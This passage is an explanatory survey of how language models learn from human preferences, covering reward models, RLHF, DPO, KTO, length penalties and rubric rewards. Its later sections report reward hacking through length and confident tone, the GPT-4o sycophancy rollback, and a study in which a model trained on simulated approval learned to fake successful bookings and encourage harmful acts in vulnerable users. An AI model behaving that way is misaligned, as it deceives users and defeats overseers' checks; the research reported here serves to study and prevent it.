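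Only a few of a person's preferences may matter in any one situation. Watson and colleagues report that when users asked for a reply to be rewritten, about 80 per cent of the changes they wanted were to formality and length. In the benchmark that Bose and colleagues used, each simulated user cared about only two to four criteria per task, but those criteria varied between tasks. A developer could therefore need to ask only a few questions for each task, but have to choose them from a long list.

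### Open questions from a language model

Someone has to write that list before a binary interface can use it, whereas an open question doesn't need one. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas explored this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, which introduced generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model interviews a person about what they want, and the system then uses the transcript to predict the person's decisions on new cases. The researchers tested it with people on content recommendation, moral judgements and rules for valid email addresses. The interviews were often more informative than instructions the participants wrote themselves, and participants said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

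GATE overlaps with binary choice. In one version, the model asked open questions, while in others it asked yes-or-no questions or invented a borderline case and asked for a verdict. The model could write each question after reading the previous answer, whereas the questions in a fixed list are written in advance.

For the carpet stain, a user answering a fixed list of questions might be asked to choose between brief and detailed instructions. If asked openly what matters to them, the user could reply, "There's a baby crawling on it, so nothing toxic." The baby's safety matters more than length or tone, and choices about style would not have revealed that concern, however many the user made.

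Open questions take users more effort to answer, and the model has to ask good ones. Watson and colleagues' chat version lost about a fifth of its users early on. In Bose and colleagues' tests, a model trained for helpful conversation asked free-form questions and scored 20 to 26 on the scale where CAPE averaged 80.8. It tended to ask everyone about their background and how they liked to learn. Bose and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark, PrefDisco, in which 29 per cent of frontier models' attempts to find out preferences produced answers that fit the user worse than a generic answer.

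The gap between 80.8 and 26 overstates the weakness of open questions. CAPE had learned from complete profiles of earlier users, and the conversational model hadn't. Even guessing the average scored far above both the conversational model and an untrained model that chose from CAPE's list of criteria. The simulated users also gave minimal answers and volunteered nothing, which hurts open questions more than ratings. A real parent might mention the baby without being asked.

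### When a binary question is focused, and when it is narrow

Binary choices are most likely to work when the designer already knows which dimension matters, can show it in a concrete contrast, and can use the answer immediately. Watson and colleagues replaced general statements with short scenarios, such as whether an email should open with "Hey there!" and a joke or with a formal greeting and the key points. They report more consistent answers but give no figures. They also offer choices such as "more formal" or "more concise" when someone asks for a reply to be rewritten. At that moment the person knows what is wrong with the reply, and if the new version is no better, they can see that and correct it immediately.

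But the email scene combines two questions. If someone likes an informal greeting and dislikes jokes, either choice will record a false preference. A general pair has a similar problem if the preference depends on context. Watson and colleagues give the example of a user who wants sarcasm with close friends and sincerity at work. One answer about sarcasm can't record both preferences, and repeating the question would only increase the confidence assigned to a wrong one.

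Forced choices also record a preference when the user has none. If a user cares about three of 15 criteria and the system asks about ten at random, on average only two answers will concern something the user cares about, and the other eight will be more or less arbitrary. These arbitrary answers are harmless if the system uses each one only for its own criterion, because the user doesn't mind the result either way, but they do harm in a system that learns from earlier users. There, an arbitrary click for "formal" also raises the predicted preference for definitions and citations. CAPE prevents this by letting users answer "no preference".

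Learning from earlier users can also make a profile look complete when it is wrong, because the system fills in preferences it never asked about with whatever similar people liked. In the earlier example, a fifth of the detail-lovers don't want worked examples, but the system will tend to give them some anyway. The designer can show users the predicted profile and let them correct it, or add a "neither" button with room for a few words. Both take more effort than a click, but they let users mention things the choices didn't cover, such as the parent's baby.

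## Training a language model on pairwise choices

Few people will make more than a handful of choices to adjust an assistant for themselves, but a developer can pay annotators to make many thousands and train one model on all of them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer trains a reward model on the comparisons and then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from becoming too different from the model it started as.

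### From backflips to chatbots

RLHF grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems for these tasks without writing a formula to score their behaviour. They showed a person two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. A network learned to predict these choices, and a standard learning algorithm trained the system to behave in ways that the network scored highly. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour as the system improved.

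The researchers used 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Training on these comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward for the robot tasks, but the Atari results were more mixed. They also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, a task that had no existing reward. People usually answered in three to five seconds, much less time than it takes to read two chatbot responses.

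OpenAI then applied the procedure to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, about 40 contractors first wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. Four responses form 6 pairs and nine form 36, so the reward model learned from between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

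When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, matching the training pairs at the expense of new ones. They solved this by using all the pairs from each prompt in a single update.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had not produced any training data had similar preferences, though they came from the same suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the training fits the model to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, which may differ from other people's.

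### One update of the reward model

The InstructGPT reward model started as a copy of the language model that had learned from the contractors' examples. The researchers removed the last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and trained the network to output a single number instead. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

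Here σ is the logistic curve, and the two r's are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

Suppose an annotator picks the two-line carpet answer, but the reward model scores it 0.5 and the nine-step answer 1.0. The gap is −0.5, which gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.38 and a loss of −ln 0.38, or 0.97. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.38), so the update pushes the gap upwards with a strength of 0.62. If the scores could change independently and the step size were 0.1, the short answer's score would rise to 0.56 and the long one's would fall to 0.94. The probability of the annotator's choice would then be 0.41.

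The push depends on how surprising the choice was:

| Gap before the update | Probability of the actual choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A misclick on an easy pair therefore has almost twice the effect of a careful choice on an even one. Christiano and colleagues reduced this problem by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This lowers the push at a gap of −3 from 0.95 to 0.44, because the surprising answer may be a slip.

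Even a well-trained reward model mispredicts many choices. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by contractors whose data they had trained on, and 69.6 per cent of choices by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other about as often, 72.6 per cent of the time.

### Scoring responses that nobody compared

Chatbot Arena ranks whole models, so each one appears in many comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. But a response in a reward model's training data usually appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to rely on features that responses share.

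The reward model's network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there were only two features, brevity and safety warnings. The short carpet answer has 1 for brevity and 0 for warnings, and the nine-step answer has 0 and 1. After the annotator picks the short one, an update to the last layer changes each weight by

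step size × push × (feature of the chosen response − feature of the rejected response)

With a step size of 0.1, the weight on brevity rises by 0.062 and the weight on warnings falls by 0.062. A short answer about wine on a sofa, which no annotator has seen, scores 0.062 higher, and a long answer about oven cleaner that includes a warning scores 0.062 lower. In a real network, training also changes the earlier layers, so the features shift, but a new response's score still tends to rise if the response is more like the chosen one than the rejected one.

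The annotator may not have objected to the warning about bleach. The comparison doesn't show whether brevity or the missing warning decided the choice, so the update changes both weights. Other pairs can correct the mistake, for example if annotators prefer a short answer with a warning to a short one without it. If brief answers nearly always lack warnings, there will be few such pairs.

### Training against the scores

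The developer can now score any number of new responses without asking anyone. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way on 31,144 prompts without human labels, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A common newer method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. The language model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and the update makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely.

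Comparing responses only within a prompt doesn't rule out a reward model that adds the same amount to every response to that prompt. Subtracting the average also cancels this amount. If the reward model adds 5 points to every carpet answer, the average rises by 5 too, and the update doesn't change.

The drift penalty reduces the reward of a response that the model has become much more likely to write:

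total reward = r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_start(y))

π(y) is the probability that the current model writes response y, π_start(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has become ten times as likely to write a response and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23. Its average over the model's own responses is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and also helps to keep its responses varied.

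The best compromise between score and penalty has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either carpet answer, and the short one scores 1 point higher. The short one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the long one if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.1. Small errors in the scores can therefore have large effects when β is small.

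### Direct preference optimisation

A developer can also skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same formula, which gives the best language model for any set of scores, and solved it for the score:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_start(y)) + β ln Z

The score of a response is thus β times the logarithm of how much more likely the best model is to write it than the starting model, plus a term for Z. Nobody can calculate Z directly, because that would mean scoring every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels out. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the current model π in place of π*, gives

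loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen)/π_start(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π_start(rejected)))

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The language model's own probabilities provide the preference scores, and each comparison adjusts those probabilities directly.

At the start, both ratios are 1, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the model becomes twice as likely to write the chosen carpet answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the gap is 0.14, and the model predicts the annotator's choice with a probability of only 53 per cent. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one would have to grow about a millionfold for the prediction to reach 80 per cent. Small changes to many tokens, which are words or parts of words, can produce that growth. If each response has 100 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of every token in the chosen response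 by about 7 per cent and lower the probability of every token in the rejected one by about the same percentage.

DPO is much simpler to run because the developer doesn't need to train a separate reward model or generate responses during training, and there are fewer settings to tune. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, and matched or beat it on summaries and short dialogues.

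However, DPO can only learn from prompts that come with a labelled pair, while a reward model can also score responses to unlabelled prompts. DPO's loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses change relative to each other. It can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. The model may then write something that isn't in the data.

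The drift penalty is weaker in DPO as well. Most pairs have only one vote, which makes them unanimous, and the best-fitting gap for a unanimous pair is infinite. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the model drifts, whatever the value of β, so the amount of drift depends partly on when the developer stops training. In RLHF, the best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores is also infinite for these pairs, but once the scores are fixed, the separate penalty still limits how far the language model moves.

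### Do the scores need to be right, or only their order?

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs to predict choice probabilities. They argue that a developer uses the scores to find better responses, so the better response only needs to have the higher score, a property they call order consistency. For example, cubing every score would distort the predicted probabilities but leave every ranking unchanged.

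This lets the developer train more simply, by splitting each comparison into two examples, a response that won and a response that lost, and training a classifier to predict from a single response whether it won. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the score. The classifier isn't shown the other response in the comparison, so a decent response that happened to face an excellent one counts as a loser. If the developer pairs responses at random, this should even out over many examples. The advantage of this method is that it works with any standard classifier, including ones based on decision trees.

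Sun and colleagues compared this method with Bradley–Terry training in more than 12,000 runs. They varied the language model, the dataset, the number of comparisons (from 5,000 to 40,000) and the share of wrong labels (from 5 to 38 per cent). Existing reward models stood in for the annotators. They tested each new reward model by using it to select the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the stand-in annotator then scored that response.

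The classifiers generally did better, and their performance dropped less as the labels got worse, but Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably wrong more often than that. If InstructGPT's contractors disagreed only because each made independent mistakes, an agreement rate of 72.6 per cent would mean each was wrong about 16 per cent of the time. Some of their disagreement was surely about taste, though, and the simulated annotators did not differ in taste.

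The test in these experiments was to pick the best of 500 responses, which uses only the order of the scores, so the argument for order consistency applies exactly. It doesn't apply to RLHF with a drift penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different language models. Suppose three responses are equally likely at the start and β is 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the best compromise is to write the top response 67 per cent of the time. Scores of 0, 1 and 1.1 have the same order, but the figure falls to 45 per cent. The experiments therefore support using classifiers to choose among finished responses, but they don't show that classifiers are better for training a language model.

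### How length becomes a target

Training against a reward model favours responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form. A language model can often score higher by writing more, even if the extra text doesn't make the response more helpful or accurate.

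The reward model learns to favour longer responses from honest choices. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 60 per cent of the time because longer responses tend to be more thorough. A reward model whose only input is which response is longer would score the longer one 0.41 points higher, and this would improve its predictions on the training pairs. The link between length and thoroughness holds for the responses that annotators saw, but a language model trained to raise its score can add length without adding anything useful.

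The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for length, but this can make brevity a goal in itself. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 points per 100 tokens. A good answer of 200 tokens with a reward of 0.8 ends up at −0.2, while an empty answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 and wins. Li and colleagues tried subtracting penalties of several strengths, and each time the responses quickly became shorter and much worse. They multiply instead:

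new reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α at 1, a response of average length keeps half its reward, and one twice as long keeps a third. The empty answer still gets 0, because there is no reward to multiply. Using the group's average length allows longer answers to prompts that need them.

Li and colleagues tested this in RLHF on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The method kept the reward gains of standard GRPO with far fewer tokens. A higher reward doesn't prove that the responses were better, because the reward model may have other biases. The maths results are clearer because a program can check the answers. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the method scored 44.0 with 8,760 tokens per response, while standard GRPO scored 41.0 with 12,885. On the MATH500 benchmark, the method scored 88.7 with 2,405 tokens, while standard GRPO scored 87.2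 with 5,788.

Multiplying requires a meaningful zero, which preference scores don't have. If two responses both score −1 and one is twice the average length, the formula gives −0.5 to the response of average length and −0.33 to the longer one, so the longer one ranks higher. Li and colleagues' analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so a developer has to convert the reward model's scores to such a range first, and the conversion affects how strongly the formula penalises length.

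### When one bias replaces another

Penalizing length can also make other behavior worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a public reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly when it had to write the answer itself. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift.

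Lamparth and colleagues explain this as bias substitution. Length and a confident tone both correlate with being chosen, so when the developer stops the model from gaining points through length, training pushes it further towards a confident tone. The penalties in this experiment were severe. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 4 points means annotators would choose the better response 98 per cent of the time, and the penalty for 100 extra tokens was enough to cancel a gap of that size. Milder penalties, or Li and colleagues' multiplication, might do less damage.

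Developers could easily miss the problem because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a successful correction from a substituted bias, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The difference appears only in what the language model writes after training. They found too little reported evidence to show that any of the 30 published remedies they surveyed had worked. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness.

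This also limits what we can conclude from remedies inside the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a weaker correlation between length and score on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, and accuracy gains of 2 to 3 points. These results are useful for a reward model, but they come from a fixed set of responses.

Another safeguard is to keep asking annotators to compare the model's current outputs. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, the player in the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. With new comparisons, annotators can mark such behaviour down once it appears. A developer who uses DPO on a fixed dataset can't correct new problems this way unless they sample new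 responses from the trained model and have annotators compare those.

### Beside rewards that a program can check

Some tasks do not need a reward model because a program can check the response. It can check whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. It could also compare a train's departure time in a response with the timetable, but no program can check whether the response is pleasant to read.

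*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible and using learned reward models for the rest. A program returns the same result every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is harder to exploit than a model's approximation of human preferences. Most questions about open-ended helpfulness can't be checked by a program, so learned reward models are still useful for them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes recent work on an alternative to learned reward models, in which an AI judge assesses a response against a list of explicit criteria and the developer combines the results into a reward.

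Checkable rewards don't solve the length problem either. Li and colleagues note that models trained on them also write more and more, because a longer chain of reasoning can slightly raise the chance of a correct answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that a developer may care about a solution's style or length as well as its correctness.

Developers can combine the two kinds of reward in one training run. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested several ways of training on maths problems and chat prompts together. When a single reward model trained on preference data scored both, the language model kept its gains in maths and achieved most of the possible gains on open-ended tasks. Smaller reward models trained on the same data also worked in the chat experiments. The results suggest that pairwise choices can be useful even for tasks with checkable answers, though all the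 reward models came from one family.

Pairwise choices are also a way to evaluate finished systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares two ways for its model to answer questions using a search engine. In one, the model acts as an agent and does the searching itself, and in the other it receives retrieved text. On 196 easy factual questions, the agent's answer won 110 comparisons, lost 43 and tied 43.

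## Training on single yes-or-no judgements

Reward models and DPO learn from two responses to the same prompt, but someone using a chatbot normally sees only one. A person who asks how to get wine out of a carpet reads the answer, perhaps tries it, and may then press thumbs up or thumbs down. The developer gets this judgement without paying anyone, and it comes from someone who had the problem they asked about. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually give feedback on one thing at a time. A restaurant review, for example, mostly describes that restaurant and seldom compares it with another.

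### Strict and lenient users

Suppose two users rank ten answers about carpets in the same order. The lenient user gives a thumbs up to the best eight, and the strict user only to the best two. They would agree on all 45 pairwise comparisons but give different ratings to six of the ten answers.

In terms of preference scores, the chance of a thumbs up from user u is

P(thumbs up) = σ(s − t_u)

where s is the response's score, t_u is the user's threshold and σ is the logistic curve. If the score is 1, a lenient user with a threshold of −1 gives a thumbs up 88 per cent of the time, and a strict user with a threshold of 3 does so 12 per cent of the time. In a comparison, the same user judges both responses, so the threshold cancels out.

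With many votes from each user, a developer could estimate each user's threshold for approving an answer along with the answers' scores. But most answers in a deployed product get one vote at most. If a strict user rejects the third-best answer and a lenient user approves the eighth-best, the labels will favour the eighth-best. Such errors average out if strict and lenient users ask similar questions. But if lawyers are strict and mostly ask about contracts, the developer may conclude that the model is bad at contracts.

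Most users click neither thumbs up nor thumbs down, and those who vote may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 900 of them are satisfied. If 1 per cent of the satisfied readers and 10 per cent of the others vote, the developer sees 9 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, even though most readers were satisfied.

### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which trains a language model on responses that someone has labelled desirable or undesirable. Like DPO, it takes its scores from the language model's own probabilities:

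r(y) = ln(π(y) / π_start(y))

DPO compares the r of the chosen response with the r of the rejected one. KTO has no rejected response to use, so it compares r with a reference point, z₀, which is the average r of the responses that the current model would write. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in RLHF's drift penalty. Each response then gets a value:

value = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the response is desirable

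value = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

loss = average of (λ − value), where λ is λ_D or λ_U to match the label

At the start of training, r and z₀ are both 0, so with a λ of 1 the loss is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1, r rises to 10 for an answer with a thumbs up, and z₀ rises to 2. The value is then σ(0.1 × (10 − 2)) = σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss falls to about 0.31. If z₀ had also risen to 10, because the model had drifted just as far on everything it writes, the loss would still be 0.5.

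Calculating z₀ exactly would require generating new responses at every step, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute. Leaving out the reference point lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, by 4 points.

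The idea comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains, about 2.25 times as much for the median person in their experiments. KTO can represent this loss aversion through its separate weights for desirable and undesirable responses, λ_D and λ_U, but both are 1 by default, which removes it. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge money.

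The weights mainly correct for unequal numbers of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable responses. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down and λ_U set to 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. A developer who cares most about preventing bad output, such as toxic text, might set the ratio below 1 to give undesirable responses more total weight.

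Labels that strongly contradict the model also have little effect in KTO, unlike in DPO. DPO's Bradley–Terry loss gives nearly the strongest possible push to a choice that the model gave a 5 per cent chance. In KTO, the push is proportional to σ × (1 − σ), which is 0.25 when r equals z₀ and only about 0.05 when σ is 5 per cent. This reduces the harm from misclicks, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn from correct labels that it does not yet predict.

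### How unpaired labels compare with pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on the same data by splitting up existing pairs and labelling each chosen response desirable and each rejected one undesirable. They trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to judge the results. KTO did at least as well as DPO at every size. The two methods didn't differ significantly for the Pythia models. For Llama models that had not first been fine-tuned on example responses, KTO was significantly better at 7 and 30 billion parameters.

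The table gives benchmark scores for a model trained on UltraFeedback. For the last row, the researchers kept only one response from each pair, which halved the data.

| Training | Maths (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
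| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |

The gains in maths and reasoning are large, and most of them remain when the training data isn't paired. On the OpenAssistant dataset, KTO with one response per prompt won 63 per cent of comparisons against a reference response, while DPO won 60 per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the result shows only that the two are close. KTO still beat DPO for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the desirable responses and raised λ_D to compensate.

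However, all of these labels began as comparisons. A response counted as desirable because it beat another one, so the labels don't reflect any user's standard for "good enough". KTO also can't represent differences between users' standards, because z₀ is the same for every label in a batch, whoever gave it. The experiments show that a model can learn well from unpaired labels, but they don't test the labels that strict and lenient users would give.

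Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to outperform KTO when preferences contain little noise and few cycles, because KTO may then ignore examples worth learning from. Sun and colleagues' classifiers, which also learned from winners and losers separately, did worse than Bradley–Terry models when few labels were wrong.

In Wang and colleagues' data, three human annotators rated each response as perfectly, mostly, slightly or not helpful. One reward model learned to predict whether all three had chosen from the top two ratings or all three from the bottom two. Another learned from pairwise preferences between similar responses to the same prompts. The yes-or-no model scored 79.9 on the benchmark RM-Bench and 71.4 on JudgeBench, and the pairwise model scored 78.5 and 68.9. These differences are small, and requiring all three annotators to agree removed many of the borderline responses, where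 the threshold for a yes matters most. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a deployed product would be noisier.

Some yes-or-no labels don't depend on anyone's threshold. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, builds on KTO to train models with feedback from running code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

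OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

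OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave each reward signal, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user wants to put all their savings into a poor business plan. An honest response scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20 per cent of the reward, the honest response has the higher total, 0.84 to 0.50. If they make up half, the flattering one does, 0.65 to 0.60.

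The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the mistake more generally as having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings would tend to do well on them. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. The problem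 was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would let problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but did not say it would stop training on user feedback.

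### Training on simulated approval

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of user approval from everything else in an update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round, the new model talked to more users, and their ratings became the training data for the next round. The experiment used 128,000 opening situations in four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking a ticket, advice on a risky action, and political questions.

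The starting model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to please users. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

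In a further test, the researchers made only some of the therapy users reward such answers. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. An average over all users could easily hide this difference. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found the trained models no worse than the original.

Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety data into the training, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Having an AI judge filter out problematic conversations worked better, although the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

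The simulation probably made targeting easier than it would be in reality, because the trained model could read background details, written by a language model, implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. We also don't know how many real users would reward such answers. Still, the booking result depends only on the user being unable to see what the model did, which is common when a chatbot uses tools. Pairwise comparisons wouldn't solve that problem, because the same user would probably prefer a false confirmation to an honest error message.

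### Splitting one verdict into many checks

A thumbs down on an answer about a carpet stain could mean that the answer was wrong, too long or merely unwelcome. A developer can ask narrower questions, such as whether the answer says to blot the stain, whether it says to use cold water, and whether it avoids recommending bleach. Each is still a yes-or-no judgement, but leaves much less room for strict or lenient interpretation than asking whether the answer is good.

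Wang and colleagues used this approach in 2025. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also used it. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response.

| Work | Who writes the checks | Who applies them | How the answers become a training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
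| Wang and colleagues | Annotators write free text, and a language model extracts the checks | A reward model | One check per training example, so nothing to combine |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A language model that sees a reference answer | An AI judge | Weighted share of checks passed, or one overall rating with the list in view |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | A language model that sees responses of varying quality | An AI judge, plus a program where possible | Weighted average score, which picks the better of two responses for DPO |

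Wang and colleagues started with written comments from more than 7,000 annotators. A language model turned each comment into checks such as "clarity: yes", and had to cite the words that supported them. The researchers dropped the 14 per cent of checks that a response only partly met, and kept a check only if the other annotators of the same response had raised something similar. About 100,000 of 1.2 million checks remained. The reward model takes a prompt, a response and one check as input, and its score is ln P(yes) − ln P(no), the log-odds that the response passes.

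This model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, well above the models trained on pairs or on overall helpfulness. Part of the gain came from extra information, because the researchers gave the model the criterion that best suited each category of test question. When they always asked about accuracy, the scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. The JudgeBench score was then no better than that of the model trained on overall helpfulness, so the benefit there came from matching the criterion to the category.

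The researchers then used checks to train a language model, Qwen3-32B. Its score on the benchmark Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the checks and to 47.5 with the pairwise reward model. But the reward model that applied the checks in this experiment also reasoned before answering, and the pairwise one didn't, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

### Adding up the answers

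Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 checks for each medical or scientific question. It marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The simplest reward is the weighted share of checks that a response passes:

reward = sum of the weights of the checks passed / sum of all weights

For the carpet, blotting might be essential, using cold water important, testing a hidden patch optional, and using bleach a pitfall. The weights add up to 2.9. A response that fails only the hidden-patch check gets 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. One that fails only the bleach check gets 2.0/2.9, or 0.69, although following it may ruin the carpet. With a fixed sum, several minor strengths can make up for a serious fault.

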